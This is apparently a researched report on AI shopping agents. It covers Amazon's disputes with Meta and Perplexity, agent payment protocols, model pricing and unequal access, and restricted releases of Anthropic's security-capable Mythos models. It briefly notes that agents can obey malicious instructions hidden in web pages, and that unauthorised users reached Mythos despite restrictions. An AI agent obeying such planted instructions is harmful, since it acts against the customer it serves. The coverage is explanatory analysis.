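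Amazon was now treating Meta's shopping agent as Meta had treated other assistants on WhatsApp. The August ruling would not necessarily help Meta in a lawsuit. The court had said only that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken a hacking law, and a company can close its website to visitors without accusing them of a crime. Amazon had already instructed several of OpenAI's web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, not to access its site. According to Modern Retail (2025), they included the one ChatGPT uses to look up live information when a user asks a question. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

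A technical block works only on agents that the platform can recognise. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, though Amazon evidently found a way to detect it. An agent that runs in a browser on the customer's own computer, like the one in Perplexity's Comet, can be much harder to tell apart from the customer. This may be why Amazon took Perplexity to court but used a popup against Meta.

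### Security, advertising and Amazon's own agent

Platforms have sound reasons to be wary of agents. An agent that stores passwords is a target for thieves, and Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store them. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage and has "no visibility" into them. Agents can also obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. And they make fraud harder to detect for shops that look for machine-like behaviour, because honest customers may now be using agents too.

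But Amazon also has advertising income at stake. It sells ads beside its search results, and an agent that compares prices has no reason to look at them. SiliconANGLE put the income Amazon could lose at tens of billions of dollars. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes that advertising is its motive. Practical Ecommerce thinks the fight is "almost certainly about control" and notes that eBay has also restricted outside agents.

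Meta could meet some of Amazon's objections by making Muse announce itself and letting Amazon's engineers inspect how it stores passwords. But it could do nothing about Amazon's wider principle, quoted by Constantin, that apps that buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." Amazon compares this to restaurants choosing whether to appear in a delivery app. Under that principle, Amazon could turn away a perfectly safe agent.

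Amazon has not always followed this principle. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, whose stationery shop does not sell on Amazon, noticed orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". An experimental Amazon tool had copied her product listings and was buying from her shop for Amazon's customers. She welcomed the sales until people began to complain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). In March 2026, Amazon announced a way for shops to choose to send it their product lists, which is closer to what it demands of Meta.

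Nobody outside Amazon can separate its concern for security from its concern for advertising, so its power is better judged by what customers can do instead. Shoppers can still buy from Amazon themselves or send their agents to another shop. In a February 2026 survey cited in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, more US online adults had searched for products in the past month on Google (71%) than on Amazon (54%). WhatsApp is harder to replace because a messaging app is of little use to people unless their friends are on it too.

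The two cases also raised different legal questions. The European Commission asked whether Meta was dominant and had harmed competition. The Ninth Circuit had to decide who "accesses" a server, so it could rule for Perplexity without deciding how much market power Amazon has.

### Protocols for purchases by agents

A shop that wants to sell to agents needs to know who it is dealing with, what the customer has agreed to, and how it will get paid. MCP is a general protocol for calling tools and doesn't cover these questions, so technology and payment companies have published protocols for shopping.

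| Protocol | Published by | What it does | Who keeps control of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | Carries an order and a payment from an agent to a shop | OpenAI decides which shops appear in ChatGPT and what commission it charges |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google and partners, September 2025 | Uses digital signatures to record what the customer authorised | Card companies and banks set their own fees |
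| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify and several large retailers, January 2026 | Covers a purchase from product search to returns | Google decides which offers its own products show |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, October 2025 | Lets a shop recognise approved agents | Visa approves agents and sets the rules for its cards |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard, April 2025 | Gives a registered agent a substitute for the card number | Mastercard registers agents and sets the rules for its cards |

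A purchase under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol starts when the agent sends the customer's basket to the shop. The shop returns the price, the tax and the delivery options. Once the customer confirms, the agent sends a payment code that only this shop can use, up to the agreed amount. The shop can still decline the order. If it accepts, it charges the code, ships the goods and deals with any complaint, as it would with any other sale.

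This would address several of Amazon's complaints about Muse, since the agent identifies itself and never needs the customer's password for the shop, but Amazon could still decline to take part.

The open protocols are free to use, but companies charge for the services around them. The shop pays its payment processor, plus the card network's usual fees if the customer uses a card. OpenAI also charged shops a commission on each sale through Instant Checkout, the feature for which it built the protocol. It said at launch that products with Instant Checkout would get no preference in ChatGPT's results. But when several shops sold the same product, having Instant Checkout would be one factor in how ChatGPT ranked them. This is a mild version of the power that Hydari and Muzaffar attribute to orchestrators.

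### What became of Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout let people buy a product inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025 with sellers on the marketplace Etsy and planned to add over a million Shopify merchants "soon", according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Forkast reports that the feature was gone by 4 March 2026. OpenAI told CNBC that the first version had not been flexible enough.

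Sales seem to have been weak. According to The Keyword, Walmart replaced its Instant Checkout integration after disappointing results and now has its own app inside ChatGPT, with its own payments and loyalty programme. Josef (2026) writes in *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* that ChatGPT now helps customers find products, while shops keep control of the checkout. He writes for Checkout.com, a payments company that benefits when shops run their own checkouts, but Walmart's arrangement fits his description. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* notes that sending buyers to a shop's own website makes ChatGPT a source of referrals, like a search engine.

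OpenAI had one of the largest audiences in the world but couldn't get enough people to pay inside its app. That is a reason to worry less that whoever owns the popular assistant will soon control the sale too. But the failure may reflect what shoppers want more than OpenAI's bargaining position. *Amazon’s fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists whether shoppers want agents to buy for them as an open question. If they come to want it, OpenAI, Google and the card networks already have the protocols in place.

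Large shops also fared better than small ones in the retreat. Walmart got an app in which customers link their Walmart accounts. Shopify's merchants can now appear in ChatGPT automatically through Shopify's catalogue, but they depend on Shopify to include them and on OpenAI to show their products.

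## What frontier models cost and who can pay

Even if every haulier and bank accepted her AI agent, the furniture shop owner would still have to pay for the model behind it. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $40 per million output tokens for their most expensive widely available models. An agent can use a million tokens on a single job, and most are billed at much lower rates, so the price per token is a poor guide to the total bill.

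### What developers charge per token

The table shows standard API prices in dollars per million tokens. The first four rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*. The last row shows what the Chinese company DeepSeek charged for an open-weight model at the end of 2025. Newer open-weight models are more capable and may cost more.

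| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (end of 2025) | $0.28 | $0.028 | $0.42 |

Input tokens are the text a customer sends to the model. A million of them fill about 1,500 pages, so a page of input to Fable 5.2 costs about half a cent. Output tokens are the text the model writes, and they cost five times as much in the first four rows. A chip can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. Output also includes the "thinking tokens" a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and Google bills for these too.

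Cached input is text the model has processed recently. The supplier stores and reuses the results of that processing, so it charges 2.5% to 5% of the normal input price for the first four models. The initial storage can cost extra. For example, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep new text ready for GPT-6.2 Astra for half an hour.

Prices can change suddenly. Until 30 November 2026, Google refunded half of what customers spent on Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. A software firm that had built a product on Carbon had its model bill double the next day, although Google had published the end date in advance.

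### The monthly bill for one agent and for a hundred

A customer can estimate the bill with a simple formula:

monthly cost = agents × tasks per agent × tokens per task × price per token

The number of tokens per task is easy to underestimate because an agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. The bill therefore grows with the square of the session's length, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, an agent on a 20-step task sends 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and so on up to 100,000 at the last, for a total of 1.05 million. A 40-step task would need 4.1 million.

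At GPT-6.2 Astra's normal prices, the 20-step task costs $9.20, with $8.40 for input and $0.80 for output. Caching lowers the cost of the 950,000 repeated input tokens to $0.38. The 100,000 new tokens cost $1.00 if OpenAI's storage price replaces the normal input price, and the output still costs $0.80. The total is then $2.18 for 1.07 million tokens, or about $2.04 per million.

This is a realistic amount for a fairly demanding task. Argon, another of Google's leading models, cost an average of $1.99 per task across Artificial Analysis' ten main tests, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Argon was then on the same half-price offer as Carbon, so these tasks would now cost almost $4 each.

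The next table assumes that each agent does 10 such tasks a day for 21 working days, or 210 a month, and that every model uses the same number of tokens and reuses cached text equally well.

| Model | Cost per task | One agent, per month | 100 agents, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.18 | $458 | $45,800 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.99 | $208 | $20,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.55 | $114 | $11,400 |
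| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.06 | $13 | $1,300 |

A full-time American worker on the median wage earns roughly $5,200 a month before tax, so one Astra agent would cost about 9% of her pay. In Kenya, which is far from the poorest country, economic output per person is about $2,200 a year, or $183 a month. An Astra agent costs two and a half times that monthly figure, a Sol agent 62% of it, and a DeepSeek agent 7%.

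If the furniture shop sells $500,000 of furniture a year, one Astra agent costs about 1% of its sales. A hundred of them would cost more than its total sales. A hundred Sol agents would still cost more than a quarter of its sales, and the shop also has to pay for timber and staff.

Whether an agent is worth its price also depends on how much labor the same money would buy. At $2.18 per task, an agent pays for itself if it saves an American clerk on $20 an hour about seven minutes. For a clerk on $1.80 an hour (about $300 a month), it has to save 73 minutes. A firm in a poor country may therefore sensibly turn down an agent it could afford.

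### Why a subscription can cost less than the API

Most people pay for AI by the month. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in the United States, it charged $8 a month for Go and $20 for the larger Plus plan. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in five plans, from Pro for individuals to Enterprise for large organisations.

A flat fee needs a usage limit because every answer takes up chip time. In September 2026, OpenAI estimated that Plus covered roughly 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, every five hours, according to the investment platform INDmoney. The range is wide because a message can require anything from a quick answer to a long job.

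If the limits for GPT-6.2 Astra are similar and the shop owner starts each task with one message, ten tasks spread over two five-hour periods would just fit within the lowest estimate. Unless she hit another limit first, she would pay $20 a month for work that costs $458 through the API.

OpenAI can afford some heavy users on its $20 plan because other subscribers pay the same and use much less. Subscribers also can't easily resell their allowance, whereas a software firm with API access can build a competing product on it. And a cheap plan attracts people who may later pay for a larger one.

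When their allowance runs out, some subscribers can buy credits for extra use. The credit rates that INDmoney lists for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are exactly proportional to their API prices, at 25 credits to the dollar. A heavy user who buys credits therefore pays by the token for that extra use.

The supplier can also change a plan's value without changing its price. OpenAI doubled the allowances for its agent products on the $100 and $500 plans, and it had earlier given new subscribers to the $200 plan a lower allowance than existing subscribers. It warns that a doubled allowance does not guarantee twice as many completed tasks, because how much work gets done depends on the model, the task and the settings.

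### Falling prices for old abilities and high prices for new ones

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, found the cheapest model at each date that reached a given score on one of six tests, and fitted a trend to its price. Depending on the test and the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not have lasted. The study compared prices per token, which overstates the saving if a cheap model needs more tokens to finish a job.

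Better training methods explain part of the fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates that developers needed only about one-sixth as much compute each year to train a model of a given ability. A developer who spent $60 million on a training run could match the result a year later for about $10 million, if compute cost the same. This saving on training doesn't translate directly into a price per token, but it lets more companies offer the same ability, and their competition pushes the price down.

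The price of the best model has fallen much less. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. More than three and a half years later, output from GPT-6.2 Astra is only a third cheaper. OpenAI's top price rose in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, up from $5 and $30 for its previous top model, according to Caixin's *OpenAI推出新模型GPT‑6 Astra API提价* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, launched Fable 5 in June at less than half the price of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview. In November, both companies cut their top prices by 20%, which left them charging the same as each other for input and output, as Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

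When only one developer's model can do something, that developer has little reason to sell it cheaply. Several competitors usually match the model within a year or so, and the price of that ability falls sharply, but by then the developer has a newer model to sell at the old price.

Customers also use far more tokens than they used to. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer cost 6 cents on GPT-4 in 2023. The same exchange costs 0.7 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol and about 0.05 cents at DeepSeek's 2025 price. But a 20-step task on GPT-6.2 Astra costs $2.18, 36 times as much as the GPT-4 question, even though each token is cheaper.

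The same request can cost very different amounts on one model. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican on a bicycle at several effort settings, which affect how long the model reasons. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max". At "high", it cost less than on the older GPT-6 Astra, where it came to 18.37 cents. At "max", it cost 40% more than on the older model, despite a 20% price cut, because the new model used more tokens. These are single drawings, so the exact ratios mean little, but they show that the effort setting can outweigh the price cut.

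OpenAI's own tests suggest that the cost of a finished job can still fall quickly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two models launched eleven weeks apart. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. Since both models have the same input and output prices and Fable's cached input is cheaper, Fable must have used far more tokens. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Willison found that its model scored slightly below Fable 5.2 on various other tests.

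Whether a customer needs the best model depends on the work. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work. But on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of projects and Opus 5.5 on 21.3%. A customer with such projects would get about twice as many usable results from Fable, so it could be the better buy even at nearly twice the cost per attempt.

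### Different prices for different customers

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for much the same product because some are willing to pay more than others. For example, OpenAI sets local prices for ChatGPT Go in some countries. If serving a light user costs OpenAI $2 a month and she would never pay $8, both gain when she buys a plan for $4. A single world price would shut out many people in poor countries, though it might be fairer in theory.

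Suppliers can do the same at the top of the market by charging more for speed. Of OpenAI's Pro plans, only the $500 one includes Ultrafast, its fastest mode. Anthropic charges double for a mode that makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster. Google charges 80% more than its standard price for priority service and 50% less for requests that can wait. Some of these price differences reflect costs, since a data centre can process less urgent requests in its quiet hours. The rest reflect how much customers will pay to avoid waiting.

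Price discrimination doesn't always favour the poor. Google offers its enterprise customers volume discounts, so a big company may pay less per token than a small one. Google's free plan excludes Gemini 4 Carbon, so people who can't afford the paid plan get a weaker model. The free plan also lets Google use what people type to improve its products, which the paid plan does not.

### When a supplier undercuts its own customers

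A software firm that builds an app on somebody else's model has a more serious problem if the model's developer sells a competing app. The developer can charge the firm so much for the model, or charge so little for its own app, that the firm can't make a profit. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

Suppose a programmer uses $600 worth of tokens a month at API prices. A firm that sells her a coding assistant has to pay the model's developer $600 and charge her more than that. The developer offers its own assistant for $200. Anthropic's cost of serving customers was about 15 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the developer spends $90 on the programmer and earns $110 before its other costs, while a firm that matched its price would lose $400. The true cost of serving her could be higher or lower than $90, because the 15 cents is an average over subscriptions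 and API sales.

In early June 2025, Anthropic added its coding agent, Claude Code, to its $20 Pro plan. Less than two weeks later, Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude and other companies' models, changed its own $20 plan, replacing 500 requests a month to the best models with $20 worth of use at API prices. Some customers used this up quickly and faced unexpected charges. Cursor apologised in July and promised refunds. It explained that new models could use many more tokens per request on long tasks.

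Cursor's plan thus limited customers to $20 of tokens at API prices, while Anthropic could include as many tokens as it liked in a plan that cost the same. This is consistent with a margin squeeze but doesn't prove one. Growing token use would have forced Cursor to change its plan even if Claude Code had never existed. Anthropic may also have been trying to win programmers from OpenAI and Google, with Cursor's troubles as a side effect.

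The law would help Cursor only a little. In the European Union, a dominant company can break competition law if its own app couldn't make a profit after paying the price it charges competitors. The developer in the example fails this test by $400 per programmer. But a court would first have to find the developer dominant, which is difficult when a code editor can buy good models from several companies. American law would help even less. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected margin-squeeze claims against a company that had no antitrust duty to sell to its competitors.

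An app maker's main protection against high prices is being able to choose among model suppliers, because a cheap model that does the job well enough limits what any model developer can charge. This protects app makers least when their customers insist on the newest model from one particular developer.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues' concept of agentic inequality can help describe how these prices affect people. They define it as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to AI agents, and divide it into three dimensions.

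Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether a legal, working service exists and whether a person can use it in practice, which also depends on money, language and digital skills. Astra may be on sale in Kenya, for example, but too expensive for a shopkeeper there.

Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and behaviour, which don't always improve together. A cheap agent may reason well but have no connection to the customer's bank, and an aggressive agent may negotiate well but handle customer service badly. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to tools to matter most.

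Quantity, meaning the number of agents someone can run, can make up for quality if the agents try different approaches. Suppose a cheap agent solves one problem in five, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 89% for ten agents. But if all ten make the same mistakes, the chance stays close to 20%. The customer also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Sharp and colleagues cite research finding that extra agents help on complex tasks, but that the benefit can be much smaller when the agents are very similar.

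At the monthly costs above, customers differ more in how many agents they can afford than in how good an agent they can afford. An American worker could pay for one Astra agent if it were useful enough. Hardly any individual could pay for a hundred, but a company with $100 million in sales could do so with about half a percent of that revenue. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents to managing a workforce, which most people have not been able to afford until now.

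They expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. It is harder to say whether this inequality is unjust. They point out that societies already accept that some people can afford much better lawyers than others, but ask whether a stricter standard should apply to agents because one person can command so many of them.

### Who uses AI and who pays

More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2026, and over 50 million, or about one user in eighteen, paid for a subscription, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Nearly half of American adults used AI chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information. Only a small fraction of ChatGPT's subscribers ran coding agents.

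These figures don't show how many people were priced out, since someone who uses a chatbot in place of a search engine may have no reason to pay for Astra. Axios also sees lack of knowledge as a barrier, because most people don't know what to do with advanced AI even where it is free. It compares this to electricity in 1930, when nearly 90% of American urban homes had power but only about 10% of farms did. Government loans later paid for lines to the farms.

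The comparison with rural electrification works better for the price of access than for the problem of knowing what to use AI for. A farmer with a new power line knew what a light bulb was for. But AI needs no new line to each home, and Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language.

### Do better agents win?

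Unequal access matters most where one person's gain is another's loss, as in bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents negotiated with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer products. The deals differed significantly depending on which models represented the two sides. Some agents also made costly mistakes, such as spending more than the buyer's budget. A person with a weaker agent could therefore lose money to a better negotiator or through her own agent's errors.

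The party with more money at stake has more reason to buy the better agent. Suppose the better agent improves the price by 3%. If the furniture shop spends $100,000 a year on deliveries, it would save $3,000, but an Astra agent costs about $4,100 a year more than a Sol agent, so the shop is better off with Sol. A haulier that negotiates $10 million of deliveries a year would gain $300,000, so it is better off with Astra. Both decisions are sensible, but they leave the smaller firm with the weaker agent in every negotiation.

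The 3% figure is invented, and nobody yet has good figures from real markets. Sharp and colleagues say automated negotiation and the use of many agents at once are largely unmeasured. They suggest comparing free and paid agents on the same tasks and having them compete with each other under controlled conditions. They also say that widely available consumer agents could instead help shoppers by comparing prices and warning them about deceptive offers. A shopper with even a mediocre agent may do better against a company's sales software than she would alone.

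### Evidence that cheap AI helps weaker workers

Several experiments with ordinary AI tools found that the least skilled workers gained the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the best workers gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to over 400 professionals and let half use ChatGPT, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers.

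Results for small firms are less encouraging. *The uneven impact of generative artificial intelligence on entrepreneurial performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave small-business owners in Kenya free access through WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser made no difference to their business results. Results improved by about 15% for owners who had been doing well before the experiment and worsened by about 8% for those who had been doing badly. Price can't explain the gap, because the tool was free for all of them.

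The support workers had an assistant that suggested replies to the problem in front of them, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Agents could make this easier by doing more of the work. But Sharp and colleagues doubt that the gains for weaker workers would survive a shift to agents that run whole processes with little human help. An inexperienced support worker benefits from an assistant that makes her as good as her colleagues, but may not benefit from an agent that can do the job without her.

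## AI companies that choose their customers: Claude Mythos and Cursor

AI developers sometimes refuse to sell their best models to customers who can afford them. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organisations, very few of them banks. In August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the code editor Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, though the two sides settled in December. Cursor could offer its customers other good models throughout the dispute, whereas a bank that wanted Mythos Preview had few alternatives for some months.

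### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It is a general-purpose model, but its programming skill also makes it very good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in or take control. Because criminals could use these abilities to attack software, Anthropic released the model only through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give companies a head start on repairing their software before attackers had something similar.

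Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Nine are technology companies: Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, but Retail Banker International, citing Reuters, reported that Bank of America had taken part from the start.

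Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 20-step task that costs $9.20 on GPT-6.2 Astra without caching would cost $28.75. But Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each for 50 organisations. The excluded banks could easily have paid these prices, but access required an invitation.

### Complaints from banks and governments

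Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the EU in late April to demand access to Mythos. It argued that European banks could not realistically test their systems against attackers using the model unless they had it too. Its president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all institutions to have Mythos so that they could compete on equal terms. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May, when no EU government had access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

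Two days later the European Parliament held a session on the risks of Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, citing the short notice. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called its absence "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*. India's national payments body and a few banks also sought early access.

Some regulators preferred a slow release. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned that broad and immediate access would endanger Swiss banks, because their security teams could not cope with everything the model might find.

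Anthropic and the White House both decided who could use Mythos, so both were responsible for excluding German banks. In April, people familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters that European banks might get the model within days or weeks. The White House then blocked Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations for several weeks, because it feared misuse and doubted that the controls needed for a wider release existed yet. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was already using the model, and the Treasury had asked for it.

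The first large expansion came in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). One was reportedly ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described as the first EU body to get access. A Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, repeated in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, includes Germany, France, India and Japan but not Britain.

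British banks were still waiting for access to Claude Mythos in mid-July. Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the British government on AI in banking, said only a very small number of banks in the country had access, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that Rees wanted Britain to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China.

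### How the restriction narrowed

Later Mythos models stayed restricted, but Anthropic changed what it withheld and from whom.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic offered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 invited organisations |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, after security checks |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners that already had Mythos Preview |
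| 9 June | Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards | Everyone |
| Mid-July | Mythos 5, after a US government order had interrupted access | Approved US organisations, and a first few abroad |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists that apply and pass vetting |

The general release in June came nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were the same underlying model at the same standard price of $8 and $40, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. On one test of scientific research, where the safeguards sometimes intervened, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Ordinary customers therefore lose little by using Fable, but its safeguards may stop a bank from using it to test its own systems by attacking them.

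Such a bank can now apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also unlocks the security abilities of less expensive models such as Opus 5.5. By default, the bank must let Anthropic keep its data for 30 days to check for misuse. The bank may not want this, since its prompts describe weaknesses in its security.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI also restricted its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested the model was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, and that companies and governments were eager to get both. OpenAI limited the first release of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol too, but ChatGPT subscribers could use it within months, by September, which made its release more like Fable 5's than Mythos's.

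Customers turned away by both companies had no obvious alternative, but each company had a reason to admit customers the other had disappointed. LaCasse, citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission access to a new model with abilities similar to those of Mythos while EU officials were pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. Within three weeks, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA. Competition may have sped up the agreement, though the White House also had a say in the timing.

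### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. It distinguishes two abilities that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. The second is writing an exploit, which in this case means finding an input that corrupts the memory in a way the attacker can use.

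To measure how well models write exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend would have predicted for a model released seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

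This seems to contradict the tests that Axios cited. Epoch AI offers two explanations for similar disagreements: some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic released, and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI's index figure is also for the ordinary GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5-Cyber may have come closer.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up over earlier frontier models, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model completed one simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

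The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded each month by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the partners were spending far more than usual on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

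Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Banks mainly wanted Mythos to find their own flaws, so if older models were nearly as good at this, the excluded banks lost less than they feared. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos was clearly better than older models at writing them, so the case for keeping it from attackers was strong. The two abilities overlap, though, because a model that can write an exploit can also prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage for defenders probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws to fix first, both of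 which save a security team a lot of work.

Some security specialists thought officials had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but said nobody yet knew how well its abilities would carry over to real attacks. The Next Web reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after its launch, despite the restriction.

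### The suspicion that danger sells

A company that calls its product too dangerous for the public gets a great deal of attention. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model launches as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and criticises commentators who repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos without checking them. The timing of Fable 5's release gives this suspicion some support, since it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

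Anthropic's choice of partners could also raise questions, because it had commercial reasons to please five of the eleven. Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply Anthropic with computing power or equipment, invest in it, or both. Chips were also scarce that spring, and an expensive model needs far fewer of them when 50 organisations use it than when everyone does.

But these five companies also make much of the software and equipment that everyone else depends on, so a security programme without them would have made little sense. Anthropic also let in Google, Microsoft and Amazon first, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to use Mythos to hold back competing developers. It did not try to keep access scarce either, since it proposed admitting about 70 more organisations and the White House objected. By November, it was charging no more for the restricted version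 than for the public one.

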